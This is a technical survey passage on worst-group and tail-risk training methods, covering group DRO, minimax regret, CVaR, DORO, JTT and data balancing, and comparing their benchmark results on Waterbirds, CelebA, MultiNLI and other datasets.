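With standard settings, group DRO barely improved worst-group accuracy over ordinary training on CelebA or MultiNLI. Both methods fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group, and once every group's training loss is close to zero, group DRO has little left to reduce. Importance weights lose their effect in large networks for the same reason. Waterbirds is a partial exception, since group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 17 points higher there even though both models fitted every training image. The theorems about importance weights describe the limit of very long training, so a difference after 300 epochs does not contradict them.

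A strongly regularized model has to make some errors on the training data, and ERM makes them in the smallest groups. With a strong L2 penalty on Waterbirds, worst-group training accuracy fell to 35.7% under ERM but was 97.5% under group DRO.

This makes some of the comparisons in the table misleading. Much of the 79-point gap on Waterbirds under early stopping (6.7% to 86.0%) exists because early stopping sharply lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy. A developer using ERM would train it in the ordinary way and get 60.0%, so the fair estimate of the gain is 26 points. On the same basis, the gain is 47 points on CelebA (41.1% to 88.3%) and 12 on MultiNLI (65.7% to 77.7%).

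A further experiment tuned the penalty and stopping point separately for each method, using worst-group accuracy on validation data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% with ERM to 91.4% with group DRO on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA, and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI. Group DRO's average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than ERM's. The gains are large and the loss in average accuracy is modest, although later benchmarks compare group DRO with stronger alternatives than ERM.

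Group DRO can help even when the groups are imperfect. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment without gender labels, substituting lipstick for gender and adding four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling. Group DRO trained on these substitute groups reached 78.9% worst-group accuracy on the original four groups, compared with 86.7% for group DRO with the correct labels and 37.8% for ERM under the same penalty. Lipstick is a close proxy for gender in photographs of celebrities, so this is only a mild test of how group DRO performs when developers choose the wrong groups.

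### Small groups and the generalization gap

Group DRO minimizes loss on the training examples, but the goal is to perform well on new ones. A group's generalization gap is its test loss minus its training loss, and small groups tend to have larger gaps because a model can memorize them more easily. On Waterbirds with a strong L2 penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Two groups with equal training losses can therefore have very different test losses.

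Sagawa and colleagues correct for this with a group adjustment that adds C/√n_g to each group's training loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant the developer tunes. The objective becomes the largest value of L_g + C/√n_g, a rough estimate of the worst group's test loss. If C is 2, the adjustment adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 examples and 0.03 to the loss of a group of 3,600, so the small group can have the largest adjusted loss even when its training loss is somewhat lower.

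The adjustment works only because the objective takes a maximum. If it took an average, the added terms would raise every model's loss by the same amount and would not change which model is best.

On Waterbirds with a strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. Setting C too high hurts performance on the larger groups. Choosing C requires enough validation examples from the rare groups. The team built the Waterbirds validation set with waterbirds split equally between land and water, and they acknowledge that tuning would be harder and noisier if that set were as skewed as the training set.

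### Whether fixed weights could do the same

Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex, the group DRO solution minimizes the weighted loss for some fixed set of weights. A developer still has to find those weights, which is as hard as solving the group DRO problem.

Without convexity, there may be no such weights. They give an example with two data points in which the best possible worst-case loss is 0.6, but the model that minimizes any weighted average of the two losses has a worst-case loss of 1.0. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, argue that this makes little difference in practice. They prove that at any local minimum of the group DRO objective, the gradient of some weighted average of the group losses is zero. That point might be a maximum of the weighted average, but then the usual algorithms would not find it, and Słowik and Bottou think the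 problem is unlikely to arise with large networks. On this view, group DRO in practice searches for a good mixture of the training data.

The mixture can matter a lot. The obvious fixed mixture gives every group equal influence. With the same tuning as in the last comparison with ERM, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, 3 and 6 points below group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, below even ERM. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that it overemphasized MultiNLI's rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO avoids this by reducing a group's weight once its training loss is low.

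### When the worst group is only noisy

Raw loss is a poor guide to which group the model could improve on, because it includes loss that no model could avoid. Group DRO can therefore give a high weight to a group that is hard to predict and a low weight to one that the model has learned badly.

Suppose a noisy group consists of questions about fair coin tosses, and a learnable group consists of questions that a good model could answer with near certainty. The current model correctly forecasts 50% on the coin tosses, which gives an irreducible loss of 0.69 nats. On the learnable group, it gives the right answers a probability of only about 61%, for a loss of 0.50 nats. The group DRO objective is the higher of the two losses, 0.69, so cutting the learnable group's loss to 0.05 would not change it.

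The online algorithm would shift weight from the learnable group to the noisy one. With η = 0.01, the noisy group's weight would be e^1.9, or about 7, times the learnable group's after 1,000 updates of each group, and about 300 times after 3,000 if the losses stayed the same. Training would then hardly improve the learnable group, which is the only one that could improve.

The imbalance can come from faulty data as well as from chance. Słowik and Bottou consider a group whose examples come from bad cameras. Its loss will always be higher than the other groups', so plain group DRO optimizes for that group alone and may make performance on the others far worse for small gains on it. *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the same failure when one model learns several tasks and some of them have wrong labels.

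The same problem can arise when the model has more information about one group than another. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) group patients by which medical tests they have had. They prove that if two groups come from the same population and one has had extra tests, the group with extra tests has a best achievable loss no higher than the other's, provided the model can ignore those tests. A group with few tests could therefore have the highest loss even if the model made perfect use of the information available.

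### Minimizing the worst excess loss

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose subtracting the unavoidable part before taking the maximum. If L*_g is the lowest loss that any model in the class can achieve on group g, the new objective is the largest value of

L_g − L*_g.

This difference is the model's regret on the group. It equals the group's excess loss if the class contains the best possible prediction for that group. In the coin-toss example, the noisy group's regret is zero and the learnable group's is about 0.50, so training focuses entirely on the learnable group.

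Subtracting constants changes the answer here because it changes which group is the worst. It would make no difference to ERM, because it lowers the average by the same amount for every model.

A model that must give everyone the same forecast shows the effect. Suppose, as before, that group A makes up 90% of the data and has a true risk of 10%, while group B makes up the other 10% and has a true risk of 60%.

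| Objective | Forecast | A's excess loss (nats) | B's excess loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss (ERM) | 15% | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| Worst raw loss (group DRO) | 50% | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Worst excess loss | 33% | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Group DRO raises the forecast until both groups have a raw loss of 0.69. At that point the forecast is nearly as good as it could be for B, whose outcomes are harder to predict, but bad for A. Group DRO was supposed to stop errors from concentrating in B, but here it concentrates the avoidable error in A. Minimizing the worst excess loss instead divides the avoidable error equally between the groups.

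Agarwal and Zhang use a similar example to prove that the two objectives can lead to different choices. The task is to estimate the means of two distributions with a single number, under squared loss. One distribution always gives 0.1, the other is a fair coin that gives 0 or 1, and the only candidate estimates are 0.3 and 0.6. DRO chooses 0.6 because its worst loss is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for the estimate of 0.3. But its worst regret is 0.21, compared with only 0.03 for the estimate of 0.3.

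They also give a case in which DRO's choice is arguably better. Three models have the following losses, where the third model's loss on group 1 is just above 0.5.

| Model | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Third | just over 0.5 | 0.4 | just over 0.5 |

Minimizing the worst regret selects the second model, while DRO selects the third. The second does very slightly better than the third on group 1 and far worse on group 2. It has the lower worst regret because the first model sets a standard for group 1 that no acceptable model comes near. Agarwal and Zhang suggest this could happen in practice when the best model for one group has overfitted. The conflict disappears if one model can do as well as possible on every group at once, because its regret is then zero everywhere.

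*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) reports that three species labelled as waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset are really landbirds. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 90.6% with the original labels and 94.1% with corrected labels, so some of its apparent error on the worst group came from mislabelling.

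Recent theory for linear regression also supports minimizing regret rather than raw loss, but only in some problems. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, 2026) lets an adversary shift the data by a limited distance instead of choosing among groups. When a model predicts many quantities at once, DRO's worst regret can exceed the best possible by a factor that grows with the number of inputs and outputs, while minimizing the worst regret achieves the best possible rate up to a constant. DRO also achieves this rate when there are only a few outputs.

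### Estimating the best achievable loss

The new objective requires L*_g for every group, which is not known in advance. The direct approach is to train a separate model on each group and use its loss as the estimate. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, estimating the minimum losses and then minimizing the worst regret takes only about three times as many examples as minimizing the worst regret alone. They also give a version that improves the estimates and the main model together.

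He and colleagues avoid the separate models by using the current gradient of a task's loss and an approximation of its curvature to estimate how far the loss can still fall. A steep gradient suggests that there is more to learn. The estimate takes little compute, but it is local, so a model stuck at a poor solution with a near-zero gradient would seem to have nothing left to learn.

The estimates are least reliable for small groups, which are often the reason for using a robust method. A separate model trained on 56 images will probably do badly on new ones, and its high loss would make the main model's avoidable errors on that group look unavoidable. An estimate that is too low leaves some of the noise in the objective, which is the problem the estimates were meant to fix. Only the differences between groups' estimates matter, because adding the same amount to every estimate does not change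 which group is worst.

To avoid overestimating each group's best loss, Konti and colleagues choose the group's separate model on one set of patients and test it on another, then lower the resulting estimate by a margin that is larger for smaller groups. For one hospital group of 123 patients, the correction cut the estimate from 0.237 to 0.027.

Their results on medical data are mixed:

- In a survey of US adults, they gave each group different features so that the groups' best losses differed more. Their method had a worst-group excess loss of 0.278, compared with 0.299 to 0.373 for three competing methods.
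- With the survey's original features, where the best losses were closer together, ordinary group DRO on the features that all groups shared did better. Its worst-group excess loss was 0.262, against 0.280 for their method.
- In heart-disease data from four small hospitals with no shared features, their method had a higher worst-group excess loss (0.219) than every alternative (0.178 to 0.201). They blame unreliable estimates for the smallest hospitals, and another part of their method that encourages the groups to share what they learn.

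All of these figures are uncertain because they depend on the estimated best losses. Konti and colleagues conclude from further experiments that using excess loss helps when the groups' best losses differ and the developer can estimate them reliably, and these figures fit that conclusion.

Calculating each group's best achievable loss is useful even if a developer never uses it in training. Słowik and Bottou recommend first checking whether these losses are acceptable. If one isn't, reweighting will not help, and the developer needs better data or a better model.

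### Errors inside a group

Both versions of the objective control only a group's mean loss, so the dilution bound also applies within each group. A mean excess loss of ε over the group allows a mean excess loss of up to ε/s on a subset that makes up a share s of it. If a developer puts all questions about dangerous chemistry into one group and reduces its mean excess loss to 0.01 nats, the model could still have a mean excess loss of 1 nat on 1% of those questions, which is enough for it to assign serious risks a probability close to zero.

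Jo and colleagues tested how well group DRO performs when the make-up of a group changes. They removed blond men with glasses from the CelebA training data, then tested on blond men with glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the original data. This test is harsher than one in which such men are rare but present in the training data, but it shows that a high score on a named group can depend heavily on which of its members are in the test set.

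Their remedy is to make the model robust to small changes within each group as well as to changes in the mixture of groups. During training, they shift the network's internal representation of each example a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, allowing larger shifts for smaller groups. This raised accuracy on the blond men with glasses to 72.1%, still well below the score on the original data. The method protects cases that the network represents as similar to its training examples, but it can leave a subset unprotected if the network represents it quite differently.

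## Worst-case risk when the groups are unknown

Group DRO protects only the groups that a developer has specified. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean loss over the worst fraction α of cases, can be computed without specifying any groups. A low CVaR means a low average loss on every subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the cases, including those nobody has noticed. However, the worst cases in a dataset are often mislabelled or impossible to predict, and training on them can make a model worse.

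### Conditional value at risk

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on 95 cases and 2.0 on another five. Its mean loss is 0.195. The worst 5% are the five bad cases, so CVaR at α = 5% is 2.0. The worst 10% also include five good cases, so CVaR at α = 10% is (5 × 2.0 + 5 × 0.1)/10 = 1.05. At α = 100%, CVaR equals the mean.

CVaR is also a form of DRO. Its uncertainty set contains every distribution that multiplies no case's probability by more than 1/α, and CVaR is the largest expected loss over that set. In the example, each case starts with a probability of 1%, so an α of 10% caps each case at 10%. The worst distribution puts 10% on each of the five bad cases and the remaining 50% on good ones, so the expected loss is again 1.05.

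For training, a third form is more convenient:

CVaR at α = min over t of [t + (mean of max(loss − t, 0))/α].

*On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* credits this formula to Rockafellar and Uryasev. With t = 0.1, the example gives 0.1 + (0.05 × 1.9)/0.1 = 1.05. The best t is the loss at the edge of the worst fraction α of cases. Cases with losses below t don't affect the gradient, and all cases above it have weight 1/α. Training can adjust t and the model together, and the combined problem is convex if the loss is.

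If training gives equal weight to a fraction α of n examples and no weight to the rest, the effective sample size is αn. With 10,000 examples and α at 1%, each training step depends on the 100 examples that currently have the highest loss.

### What a low CVaR guarantees

Take any subpopulation with a share s of the data, where s is at least α. Looking only at that subpopulation multiplies its members' probabilities by 1/s and everyone else's by zero. Since 1/s is no more than 1/α, the resulting distribution is in CVaR's uncertainty set, and therefore

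mean loss on the subpopulation ≤ CVaR at α.

The proof does not depend on which subpopulation is considered, so the bound covers patients with an unrecorded trait as well as those in a hospital's own categories. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe CVaR as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of size α, which makes it the smallest bound that holds for every subpopulation of that size.

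The bound weakens when s is less than α. The subpopulation then fills only a fraction s/α of the tail, so if losses are never negative, its mean loss can be as high as α/s times the CVaR. A CVaR of 0.2 at α = 10% allows a mean loss of 2 on a subpopulation with 1% of the data, and 20 on one with 0.1%. This is the dilution bound applied to the tail instead of the whole dataset. Lowering α protects smaller subpopulations but leaves fewer examples to learn from. To protect a subpopulation that makes up one in 100,000 examples, a developer with a dataset of 10 million would have to rely on about 100 examples at a time.

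Duchi and Namkoong also consider data from several hidden groups with different means and the same amount of normally distributed noise, where the model has to estimate all the means with one value under squared loss. ERM gives the average of the group means, weighted by group size. They show that as α falls to zero, the CVaR solution approaches the value that minimizes the worst group's loss, as if the developer had known the groups. This result assumes perfect knowledge of the distribution, which no finite dataset can give.

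### Divergence balls

The uncertainty set can also be defined by a limit on divergence from the training distribution, instead of a cap on each case's weight. The distributions within that limit form a ball, and the limit is its radius. One such measure, the chi-squared divergence, is the average of (r − 1)² over the training distribution, where r is the factor by which the other distribution multiplies a case's probability. Some papers halve this average.

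For a subpopulation with share α, r is 1/α inside it and zero outside, so its divergence is 1/α − 1. A ball of radius 9 is therefore just large enough to include every subpopulation with at least 10% of the data. The ball also contains all of CVaR's uncertainty set at 10%, so its worst-case loss is never lower than CVaR. Unlike that set, it includes distributions that multiply a few cases' probabilities by more than ten. In the earlier example, the ball allows the five bad cases to have 70% of the probability instead of 50%, which raises the worst-case loss from 1.05 to 1.44.

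The chi-squared objective also has a threshold t, but it penalizes the square of each loss's excess over t, so a case far above the threshold has more influence than one just above it. CVaR weights both cases equally. Duchi and Namkoong study a family of divergences with a parameter k, where k = 2 gives chi-squared and CVaR is the limit as k goes to infinity. For a fixed radius, a lower k gives a larger ball and more protection, but training can need more data. For any finite k of 2 or more, the error in the worst-case loss shrinks like n^(−1/2), ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving it takes four times as many examples. At k = 1.5 the rate is n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as many. Duchi and Namkoong prove that no method can achieve a better rate in general, because the worst-case loss can depend on events too rare to appear in the sample.

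Wasserstein balls, another common choice, let the worst-case distribution move the inputs themselves instead of only reweighting them.

### When badly served users leave

A service that works badly for some users may lose them, and the next model then has less data about people like them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) model this feedback loop in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. In each round, every group gains some new users, loses some existing ones, and supplies data for the next model. The fraction of existing users who leave a group rises with the model's loss on that group.

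Suppose each of two groups gains 1,000 users each round and loses a fraction of its users equal to its error rate. A group with 10% error settles at 10,000 users, where arrivals match departures, but a group with 40% error settles at 2,500. The second group then supplies only a fifth of the data, so ERM gives it less weight, which may increase its error further.

The loop can start even if the model initially treats both groups equally. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, half the users have the value −1 and half have +1, and the model estimates both with a single number. An estimate of zero fits both groups equally well, but they prove that under ERM any small imbalance between the groups grows, and the estimate drifts towards one of them.

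They propose minimizing the worst-case loss over a chi-squared ball large enough to include the smallest group. If that loss stays below a certain level in every round, no group's share of the users falls below the chosen minimum. They acknowledge that this condition is hard to check in practice. In a simulated classification task where two groups started at equal size, ERM's accuracy on the group that became the minority fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs. The robust method kept it at about 80%.

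They also tested the method on people, using systems that suggest the next word as someone types a tweet. The training data mixed tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English, without dialect labels. A thousand online workers each copied ten tweets in one dialect, then rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. The team used these answers to simulate how the user base would change over time. In the simulation, the robust method raised median satisfaction among the minority dialect's users from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and their retention rate from 0.70 to 0.85, while slightly worsening results for the majority. This is moderate evidence for the method but weak evidence for the loop, because nobody left a real service and the workers were copying a dialect assigned to them.

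### Tests on rare and difficult inputs

Duchi and Namkoong trained digit classifiers on 60,000 images of handwritten and typewritten digits, varying the typewritten share from 0% to 10%. The classifiers received no labels distinguishing the two types. The table gives percentage error rates on typewritten test digits for ERM and the chi-squared objective.

| Typewritten share of training data | All digits, ERM | All digits, robust | Digit 9, ERM | Digit 9, robust |
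|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35 | 16.78 | 30.12 | 25.98 |
| 0.1% | 12.14 | 10.40 | 21.95 | 17.03 |
| 1% | 6.01 | 5.18 | 10.73 | 5.81 |
| 10% | 2.10 | 0.61 | 3.44 | 0.59 |

The robust method lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by at most 0.2 percentage points. It cut the overall error on typewritten digits by 71% when 10% of the training images were typewritten, but by only 14% when 0.1% or 1% were. With no typewritten images in training, the overall improvement was small, and the error on the digit 6 rose from 35.6% to 38.4%.

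On a regression task, predicting violent crime rates in US communities, the robust method greatly reduced the largest errors and slightly raised the median error. A third test, on photographs of 120 dog breeds, is harder to interpret because average performance also improved, which should not happen with a method that gives up average performance to protect the tail. The share of images for which the right breed was among the model's top five guesses rose from 3% to 17% for the worst breed and from 28% to 38% overall. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that the robust objective also acted as a regularizer, which may account for some of the improvement on the worst breeds.

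### Why the ordinary classifier can already be optimal

When the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a right answer, none of these methods measures how unevenly errors fall across groups. If a model's error rate is e, its CVaR at α is e/α, or 1 if e is larger than α, so a model with fewer errors never has a higher CVaR. At α = 10%, a model that errs on 5% of every group has a CVaR of 50%, while a model that errs on 4% of all cases has a CVaR of 40%, even if all its errors are in a single group.

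This happens because the uncertainty set includes a "subpopulation" made up of the model's own mistakes. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved the result for divergence balls in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*. They also showed that training on a smoother loss such as log loss, as is done in practice, doesn't remove the difficulty. For binary classifiers, any solution that robust training reaches is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss, one that penalizes large errors more. The steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers, and training still optimizes for accuracy on the original distribution.

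Hu and colleagues restrict the uncertainty set by grouping the data in advance, as group DRO does. They compared this with ERM and an unrestricted divergence ball, using linear classifiers on four datasets in which each class had hidden subcategories. They measured ordinary error and the error under the worst reweighting of the subcategories within limits they set. The unrestricted method did worse than ERM on both measures in all four datasets. The grouped method had the lowest worst-case error every time, but its ordinary error was higher than ERM's. In a letter-recognition task, it cut worst-case error from 52.1% to 43.0% and raised ordinary error from 17.5% to 34.2%.

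Another way to reduce worst-case risk is to choose at random among several models. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of five models that are each 90% accurate, no two of which misclassify the same case. Each model alone has a CVaR of 100% at α = 10%. Picking one of the five at random for each query gives every case at most a 20% chance of error, so CVaR falls to 20% while average accuracy stays at 90%.

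Zhai and colleagues build such a set of models by training them in sequence and increasing the weight on examples that earlier models got wrong. On four datasets, the resulting mixture had a lower CVaR than ERM when α was small. Training 30 models took only three to six times as long as training one, because each new model started from a partly trained one. The mixture lowers CVaR by spreading the errors out rather than removing them. Zhai and colleagues point out that people could exploit the randomness, for instance by resubmitting a credit card application until one of the models approves it.

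The objection is weaker when the model's probabilities matter as well as its yes-or-no answers. Log loss distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 30%, so two models with the same error rate can have very different CVaRs. But log loss has its own problem when outcomes are partly random.

### Outcomes that nobody could predict

If each event in a set has a 5% chance of happening and nothing indicates which ones will, the right forecast is 5% for all of them. The log loss of that forecast is 3.0 when an event happens and 0.05 when it doesn't, so the worst 20% of cases are the 5% that happened plus another 15% that didn't. Events that happened make up a quarter of that tail, so the constant forecast that minimizes CVaR at α = 20% is 25% instead of 5%. At α = 10%, it is 50%.

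If an unlikely event has a true chance of π, minimizing CVaR in this example gives a forecast of π/α, up to a limit of 50%. The forecast is distorted because CVaR chooses its tail after seeing the outcomes, which amounts to weighting examples by their answers. Because of the 50% limit, the yes-or-no answer doesn't change, and Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for divergence balls when the model can represent any function. A classifier might therefore be unharmed, but a forecaster would overstate small risks by a factor of five or ten.

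Duchi and colleagues avoid this by averaging the loss over each input's possible outcomes before selecting the tail, so their objective is the CVaR of the expected loss given the input. In the example, every event has the same expected loss, so the tail is no different from the rest and the best forecast is again 5%. True probabilities minimize the expected log loss on every input, so they also minimize this version of CVaR if the model can represent them. If the model class is limited, noisy inputs can still dominate the tail, as noisy named groups can dominate group DRO.

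A line through the origin that has to fit two groups, one on each side of zero, illustrates the difference. The majority, with 85% of the data, slopes upwards and is very noisy. The minority slopes downwards and has no noise. ERM follows the majority and has a mean error of 1.0 on the minority and 0.8 on the majority. Ordinary CVaR concentrates on the noisiest points, most of which belong to the majority. The version that averages over outcomes concentrates on the minority instead, and its solution is close to the flat line that does about equally well on both sides.

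The hard part is estimating the expected loss for a given input. If several people label each input, a developer can average the losses over their labels. Most datasets have only one label per input, so Duchi and colleagues assume that similar inputs have similar expected losses. One noisy example then cannot raise the objective much unless its neighbours also have high losses. A smoothness setting determines how widely the losses are shared. At one extreme the method becomes ERM, and at the other it becomes ordinary robust training on individual losses.

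The guaranteed rate of learning is very slow when inputs have many dimensions. In the best case they analyse, the error shrinks like n^(−1/(d+1)), so with ten dimensions, halving the error could take about 2,000 times as much data. The method did much better in their simulations. Even with 50 dimensions, it beat both ERM and ordinary robust training on the hardest 5% of inputs once it had more than 1,000 examples. They also report that it typically did better on unseen subpopulations in three real tasks involving word similarity, wine quality and criminal reoffending.

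### Mislabelled cases and outliers

Wrong labels are harder to deal with, because a model that gives the right answer has a high loss on them. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) tested this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. CVaR and the chi-squared objective both had lower and less stable accuracy than ERM, on average and on the worst demographic group. The team then removed the 1,000 training examples, out of 5,049, that an ordinary model found hardest, and both robust methods became stable and accurate. Randomly flipping 20% of the remaining labels made both methods unstable again but barely affected ERM. The label-flipping result is more convincing than the removal result, because the 1,000 hardest examples may have included valid but unusual cases as well as errors.

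Their remedy, DORO, discards the small fraction ε of examples with the highest losses in each batch and applies the robust objective to the rest. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The CivilComments task is to detect toxic online comments. The CelebA figures use 16 overlapping groups, so they are not comparable with the group DRO results for that dataset.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
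|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

DORO improved on plain CVaR in every case, though only slightly on COMPAS. Plain CVaR beat ERM only on CelebA, where it also lowered average accuracy from 95.0% to 82.8%. Even these results depended on group labels, because the team used worst-group accuracy on validation data to select the final models and tune α and ε. They tried several ways of selecting a model without group labels and found none satisfactory, so a developer who knows nothing about the groups should expect worse results than those in the table.

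The best α on CelebA was about 25%, but the smallest group had only 0.8% of the data. At that setting, the guarantee for the smallest group is about 30 times weaker than for a group with a quarter of the data. DORO's own guarantee is also loose. It bounds the worst group's loss by the larger of three times the DORO objective and (3σ/α)·√(ε/(1 − ε)), where σ² bounds the mean squared loss. With σ = 1 and ε = 1%, the second quantity is about 3 when α = 10% and about 30 when α = 1%.

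*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that the DORO algorithm has no proof of convergence and can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data.

More fundamentally, high loss alone cannot distinguish a mislabeled example from a correctly labeled one that the model predicts badly. If ε is 0.5% and the model's worst errors fall on a valid subpopulation with 0.3% of the data, DORO may discard that whole subpopulation. Hashimoto and colleagues had already warned that a high-loss group created by an adversary can look just like a minority. A developer who wants to protect very rare cases needs other evidence that those cases are labeled correctly, such as a second opinion on each one.

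### Recent work on tail risk

*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026), which trains neural networks to hedge financial positions, also addresses the shortage of examples in the tail. It uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, to fit a standard curve to the losses above a high threshold and extrapolate to more extreme ones. Training then minimizes the CVaR of the fitted curve instead of the average of a handful of observed losses. The estimate assumes that the most extreme losses follow the same curve as the milder ones. It also covers only how large extreme losses could be, not which inputs would cause them, so the method suits financial losses better than errors on an unknown type of question.

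Similar objectives have reached language models, where *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) concentrates training on the prompts with the worst results.

Conformal risk control uses held-out examples to set a finished system's decision threshold so that the expected loss on new cases stays below a chosen limit. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends this guarantee to CVaR and includes the threshold-setting step in training. In its experiments, this worked significantly better than adding ordinary risk control after training. The guarantee requires a loss that only rises or only falls as the threshold increases. It also requires new cases to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, which roughly means that they come from the same source. Someone searching for inputs that the model gets wrong would break this condition.

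## How worst-group methods compare with simple baselines

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, while CVaR needs no group labels but often helps little. Researchers have since looked for methods that need fewer labels and tested whether group DRO beats much simpler methods. On most standard tests, sampling the groups equally does about as well as group DRO, provided the developer has some group-labelled data for choosing between models.

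### Inferring the groups from errors

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use an ordinary model's mistakes in place of group labels. A model that stops training early tends to have learned an easy shortcut and little else, so its errors should include many of the examples where the shortcut fails. Their method, JTT, has three steps:

1. Train a model with ERM for a limited number of epochs.
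2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Train a second model on all the data, repeating each example in the error set a fixed number of times.

The developer chooses the number of epochs and repeats by measuring worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which therefore still needs group labels. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | JTT | Group DRO |
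|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 75.9 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 64.4 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 68.0 | 72.6 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 60.5 | 69.3 | 69.9 |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. Waterbirds on land, the worst group, make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training images but 19% of the error set, which contains 87.5% of them. However, more than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, which fit the shortcut but belong to the rarer class. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every example in the error set with a random one from the same group left it almost unchanged, at 86.0%. JTT therefore seems to work mainly by changing how much each group counts in training, rather than by selecting particular examples.

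Both JTT and CVaR put extra weight on examples with high losses, but CVaR reselects them throughout training. On Waterbirds, the worst group's share of the examples that CVaR selected varied between 1% and 10%. JTT also did worse when Liu and colleagues updated its error set more often. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 88.6% with an update every 50 epochs to 77.1% with one every 10.

### Balancing the data

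If JTT works by changing the mixture of groups, a developer with group labels could balance the groups directly. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested balancing groups by subsampling and by a form of reweighting that draws examples from small groups more often. They also used both methods to balance classes, which needs no group labels.

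They tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method, including ERM, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. They ran each combination five times. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
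| JTT | No | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Class reweighting | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO leads only because of its MultiNLI result. On the other three datasets, it averaged 81.3% and group subsampling averaged 82.2%. JTT's average gain over ERM was 0.6 points, compared with 16 in its original paper, mostly because ERM did much better here. On CelebA, ERM reached 79.7%, compared with 47.2% in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The wider search over settings is a plausible reason, though the two set-ups may differ in other ways. This difference in ERM's score is larger than most gains that papers report for new methods, so only comparisons within a single paper are very informative.

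Subsampling achieved its results with very little data, using 224 of the 4,795 training images on Waterbirds. Across the four datasets, an epoch typically took 5 minutes, compared with 39 for group DRO. Subsampling also depended much less on regularization. Without early stopping or a strong penalty on large parameters, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for group reweighting and 10 for group DRO, but by only 1.5 for subsampling. The theory of fading weights would predict this, since subsampling changes which examples the model sees. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the benchmarks are too easy or the methods that keep all the data fail to make good use of it.

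### Retraining only the last layer

A neural network's earlier layers turn an input into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer combines these into a prediction. A network that misclassifies waterbirds in a forest may lack features that describe the bird, or it may have them but rely on the background anyway.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on Waterbirds and then tested them on images of birds against a plain grey background. A network trained on the usual data, where 95% of backgrounds match the bird, had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on grey ones. A network trained without any mismatched backgrounds scored only 38.4% on ordinary images but 94% on grey ones, close to the 95.5% scored by a network trained only on grey backgrounds.

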